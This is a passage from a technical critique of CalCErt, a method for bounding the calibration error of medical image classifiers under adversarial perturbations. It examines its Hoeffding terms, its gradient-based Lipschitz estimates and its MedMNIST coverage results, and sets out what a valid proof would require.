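$$|\hat A_k - \hat P_k| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R$$

Suppose a bin has a measured miscalibration of 0.05 and holds 100 images, with $\alpha = 0.05$, $L_k = 0.5$ and $R = 0.1$. The limit is then 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.24. The middle term, which comes from the small sample, makes up more than half of the total. With 10 images the limit would be 0.53, and with 1,000 it would be 0.14.

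Small samples are common in medicine. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) argues that the guarantees for prediction sets hold for a calibration set of any size but may be of little practical use when the calibration set is small.

Fillioux and colleagues approximate $L_k$ to first order by the length of the gradient of the confidence at the unaltered image. This takes far less computation than smoothing.

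### Tests on medical images

Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on 11 classification tasks from MedMNIST, a standard collection of small medical images that includes blood cells, skin lesions and retinas. They used three sizes of vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They calculated the limits from validation images and checked them on test images altered with Gaussian noise or one of four standard attacks (FGSM, BIM, RFGSM and PGD). All perturbations had an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, which is less than half the ℓ2 length of changing every pixel in a 32 by 32 colour image by one brightness level.

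The experiments compare CalCErt with two baselines that fine-tune the model on perturbed images and use the calibration error measured on such images as the limit. One baseline always perturbs the images with random noise, and the other uses the same attack as the test. Coverage is the share of bins in which the calibration error measured in the test stays within the limit.

On eight tasks with familiar data, CalCErt's coverage was between 90% and 99%, while the baselines mostly reached between a third and a half. Coverage was much lower on three sets of organ scans, which Fillioux and colleagues treat as shifted data because the training and test images differ somewhat. The table gives coverage for ResNet-18 in percent.

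| Data | Method | Noise | FGSM | BIM | RFGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | CalCErt | 99 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Familiar | Attack-specific baseline | 35 | 41 | 39 | 43 | 43 |
| Shifted | CalCErt | 57 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 23 |
| Shifted | Attack-specific baseline | 20 | 27 | 23 | 27 | 27 |

On shifted data, CalCErt did slightly worse than the attack-specific baseline under RFGSM and PGD. Results were better for the vision transformers, where coverage was often 60% or more and reached 93%, compared with at most 43% for the baselines. The 2026 thesis describes clean validation data as often unrealistic in medical imaging, where labels can be wrong and scans differ between sites, so a hospital should probably expect some shift of this kind.

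#### How loose the limits are

A loose limit can easily have high coverage, and a limit of 1 in every bin would have 100% coverage. On familiar data, the average distance between CalCErt's limit and the measured error was about 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the network and the attack. In a bin for confidences from 0.5 to 0.6, the gap between accuracy and confidence can never exceed 0.6, so a limit 0.5 above a measured error of 0.1 would not rule out any possible error.

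The distances are smaller on shifted data, at 0.17 to 0.32 for ResNet-18. But the measure ignores the sign, so a limit that is 0.2 too low counts the same as one that is 0.2 too high. Fillioux and colleagues warn against reading the smaller distances as an advantage, because the shift breaks the assumption that validation and test images come from the same distribution.

The baselines are also easy to beat because they use a measured error as the limit, with no allowance for sampling variation. Even if nothing changed between validation and test, the error in a new sample would exceed that limit about half the time. Adding the same Hoeffding term to a baseline would make the comparison more informative.

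### Why the gradient at one point is not enough

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) state in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm in the region. The norm at the centre can be much smaller.

The gradient of the confidence is smallest where the softmax is saturated, meaning that the confidence is so close to 1 that it barely responds to small changes in the raw scores. Suppose a two-class model gives a scan a raw score of 8 in favour of "healthy", and the score falls by 80 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. The model's confidence is $1/(1+e^{-8}) = 0.9997$, and the gradient of the confidence at the scan is 0.027, so CalCErt would allow a drift of 0.0027 at $R = 0.1$. The table compares this straight-line prediction with the actual confidence as the scan moves in the steepest direction.

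| Distance moved | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest confidence predicted from the gradient | 0.9997 | 0.9990 | 0.9983 | 0.9977 | 0.9970 |
| Actual confidence | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 |

If 100 such scans share a bin and 98 of them are correct, the measured miscalibration is 0.02 and the limit is about 0.16. An attacker who moves every scan almost the full distance lowers the classifier's confidence on each to about 0.5 without changing any predicted label. Accuracy is still 98%, so the actual miscalibration is about 0.48.

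Sampling more gradients doesn't solve the problem. To compute their robustness score, CLEVER, Weng and colleagues measured gradients at random points in the ball and estimated the largest one using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

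His counterexample puts a staircase function that rounds each input to one of, say, 255 levels in front of a network. The gradient is then zero at almost every point, so random sampling finds only zeros, even though the network is about as easy to fool as before. The same thing can happen when saturated units have gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero without warning. CalCErt relies on even less information than CLEVER, because it uses only the gradient at the image itself.

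A detector for attacked images has the same weakness when it relies on a local estimate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three levels of protection. Protection is fully certified if a valid constant is known for all inputs, conditionally certified if the local estimate is large enough for a particular input, and otherwise empirical. For one CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack within the tested radius, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections were certified. By the paper's definitions, CalCErt's coverage figures are empirical.

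### Labels that change under attack

Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the sampling error on unaltered images. The term it is meant to bound, $|A_k(\gamma) - \hat A_k|$, also includes any accuracy lost when an attack changes predicted labels.

This can break the bound even when the Lipschitz constant is valid. Suppose 100 tissue images each have scores of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12 for three classes, and 45 of the predictions are correct. The bin is perfectly calibrated. With $L_k = 0.2$ and $R = 0.1$, the bound is 0 + 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. An attacker shifts slightly more than 0.01 from the leading class to the runner-up in each of the 45 correctly classified images. All 45 predicted labels change, so accuracy falls to zero. Mean confidence barely changes, so the calibration error rises to about 0.45.

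The bound does not have this problem in the higher bins if $L_k$ is valid. As an image is perturbed continuously, its label can change only at a point where two classes tie for first place, and two tied classes cannot both score above 0.5. So if a valid $L_k$ guarantees that the confidence stays above 0.5 throughout the ball, it also guarantees that the label does not change.

### Images near a bin edge

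An attack can also move images from one bin to another. Fillioux and colleagues avoid this by shrinking each bin to a "robust sub-bin" and applying the bound only to images whose confidence stays inside it. If confidence can drift by 0.02, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has to shrink to the range from 0.82 to 0.88. If it can drift by 0.05, as in the first example, a bin of that width would shrink to nothing, and a bin of width 0.2 would lose half its range.

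Fillioux and colleagues do not state how many bins they used. The coverage figures for ResNet-18 on shifted data all match multiples of 1/30 to two decimals, which would fit ten bins on each of the three datasets. If they did use ten bins, the sub-bins are narrow unless the gradients are small.

The exclusion makes the guarantee harder to use. A doctor who reads a confidence of 0.85 on a scan that may have been altered does not know whether its original confidence was in the sub-bin, near the edge or in another bin. The limits also don't give a limit on the calibration error of the whole dataset. If 40% of images lie too close to an edge, assuming the worst case for them, as for inputs without a certified label, adds 0.40 to that limit. The CCE of Emde and colleagues covers the whole dataset by letting predictions change bins. Fillioux and colleagues do not cite that work or compare the two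 methods.

### What the violations show

The measured error exceeded CalCErt's limit in 1% to 10% of bins on familiar data. Some violations would occur even if every step of the derivation were valid. Each bin's limit has up to a 5% chance of failing, so with ten independent bins the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 40%. The measured error can also exceed a valid limit by chance if the bin holds only a few test images.

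However, sampling probably does not explain all of the violations. For the smallest vision transformer, coverage was 99% under Gaussian noise but 91% under FGSM, RFGSM and PGD, even though the limits come from the same validation images in every case. The extra violations suggest that the attacks changed the confidence or accuracy by more than the formula allows, which the two examples above show is possible.

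It is also hard to say what rate of violations to expect, because Fillioux and colleagues replaced each bin's statistical term with a single term for all bins. They did this because some bins held too few images for a stable estimate, but those bins need the largest terms. If the shared term is 0.14, which is right for 100 images, a bin with 10 images gets a third of the 0.43 it needs, and the 5% allowance no longer applies to that bin.

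The absence of violations does not prove that a limit is valid, either. CalCErt had perfect coverage on five of the eight familiar datasets, but only for the perturbations tested. The four attacks are general-purpose, and a search for the worst calibration error in each bin might produce larger errors. Coverage also gives every bin equal weight, so a bin with five images counts as much as one with 5,000, and high coverage does not mean that the limit holds for most patients.

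When the limits failed, they failed by less than the baselines' limits did. This is useful to know in practice, but a proven bound should fail no more often than its stated error probability allows.

### Limitations and use as a diagnostic

Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step and acknowledge that sparse bins make the limits loose. They tried bins with equal numbers of images, but these often came so close to overlapping that sub-bins were hard to construct. They also note that local Lipschitz constants can be large enough to make the limit useless, and that CalCErt does not guarantee accuracy under attack. They treat that accuracy as a separate question about classification, although it is part of the quantity they bound.

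The paper discusses Lipschitz constants only in terms of bounds that are too loose. Using the gradient at one point can make the bound too low, which is a more serious problem. The paper describes its formula as holding for every perturbation within the radius, but this approximation does not support that claim.

CalCErt is still useful as a quick diagnostic. It shows a hospital which bins are already badly calibrated, which have too few images to judge, and where confidence is sensitive to small changes. A large gradient is evidence of sensitivity, because a small enough step in its direction changes the confidence at that rate, but a small gradient is only weak evidence of stability, particularly when the confidence is close to 1. The hospital could therefore use CalCErt to compare several models before spending time on attacks, and then attack the bins that look safest as well as those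 that look worst. Taking the largest gradient from several points around each image would make the diagnostic more cautious, but it still wouldn't be a proof.

### What a proof would need

The hardest requirement is a valid local Lipschitz bound. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, compute one by propagating bounds on the gradient backwards through the network that hold at every point in the region. An exact method took 16 seconds on a toy network with 32 units per layer and timed out after 1,000 seconds on one with 64. Shi and colleagues' method also handles small image classifiers. The table gives its average upper bounds for raw scores in the ℓ∞ norm.

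| Network | Product of layer constants | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |

These bounds are valid and much tighter than the product, but a constant of 18,638 would still allow a raw score to change by almost 19 when no pixel value changes by more than 0.001, which is enough to take a confidence from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The networks in CalCErt's tests are far deeper.

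Another approach keeps the gradient at the image and adds a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use such limits on curvature to certify labels, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same idea. For a smooth confidence $z$ whose gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most $M$,

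$$|z(x+\gamma) - z(x)| \;\le\; \|\nabla z(x)\|_2\,R + \frac{M R^2}{2}$$

CalCErt leaves out the last term. For the scan with confidence 0.9997, that term is about 3.1 at $R = 0.1$, so the formula correctly gives no assurance. If the raw score fell by only 5 per unit of distance instead of 80, the whole right-hand side would be 0.012, while a limit based on the steepest possible slope would be 0.125. Singla and Feizi tested their certificates on networks with two to four layers and found that deep networks trained without a curvature penalty can have very large curvature bounds.

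Vision transformers raise a further difficulty because their standard attention layers, which let image patches influence one another, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this is because the input determines the weights the layer applies to it. A finite constant does exist within a small ball, but it has to be computed. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. A hospital free to change its model could choose a network with a proven constant and lose some accuracy, but CalCErt is meant to avoid such a change.

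Even if the hospital had valid constants for its validation images, future patients' scans might have steeper confidence functions. To cover those scans, the hospital could compute a new constant for each one, or estimate the average drift from the validation images and add an allowance for sampling error. For bins below 0.5, it would also need separate label certificates or an allowance for every label that might change.

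The statistical problems are simpler to fix. Each bin needs its own Hoeffding term, based on the number of images that remain in its sub-bin. A Bonferroni correction for ten bins raises the term for 100 images from 0.14 to 0.17.
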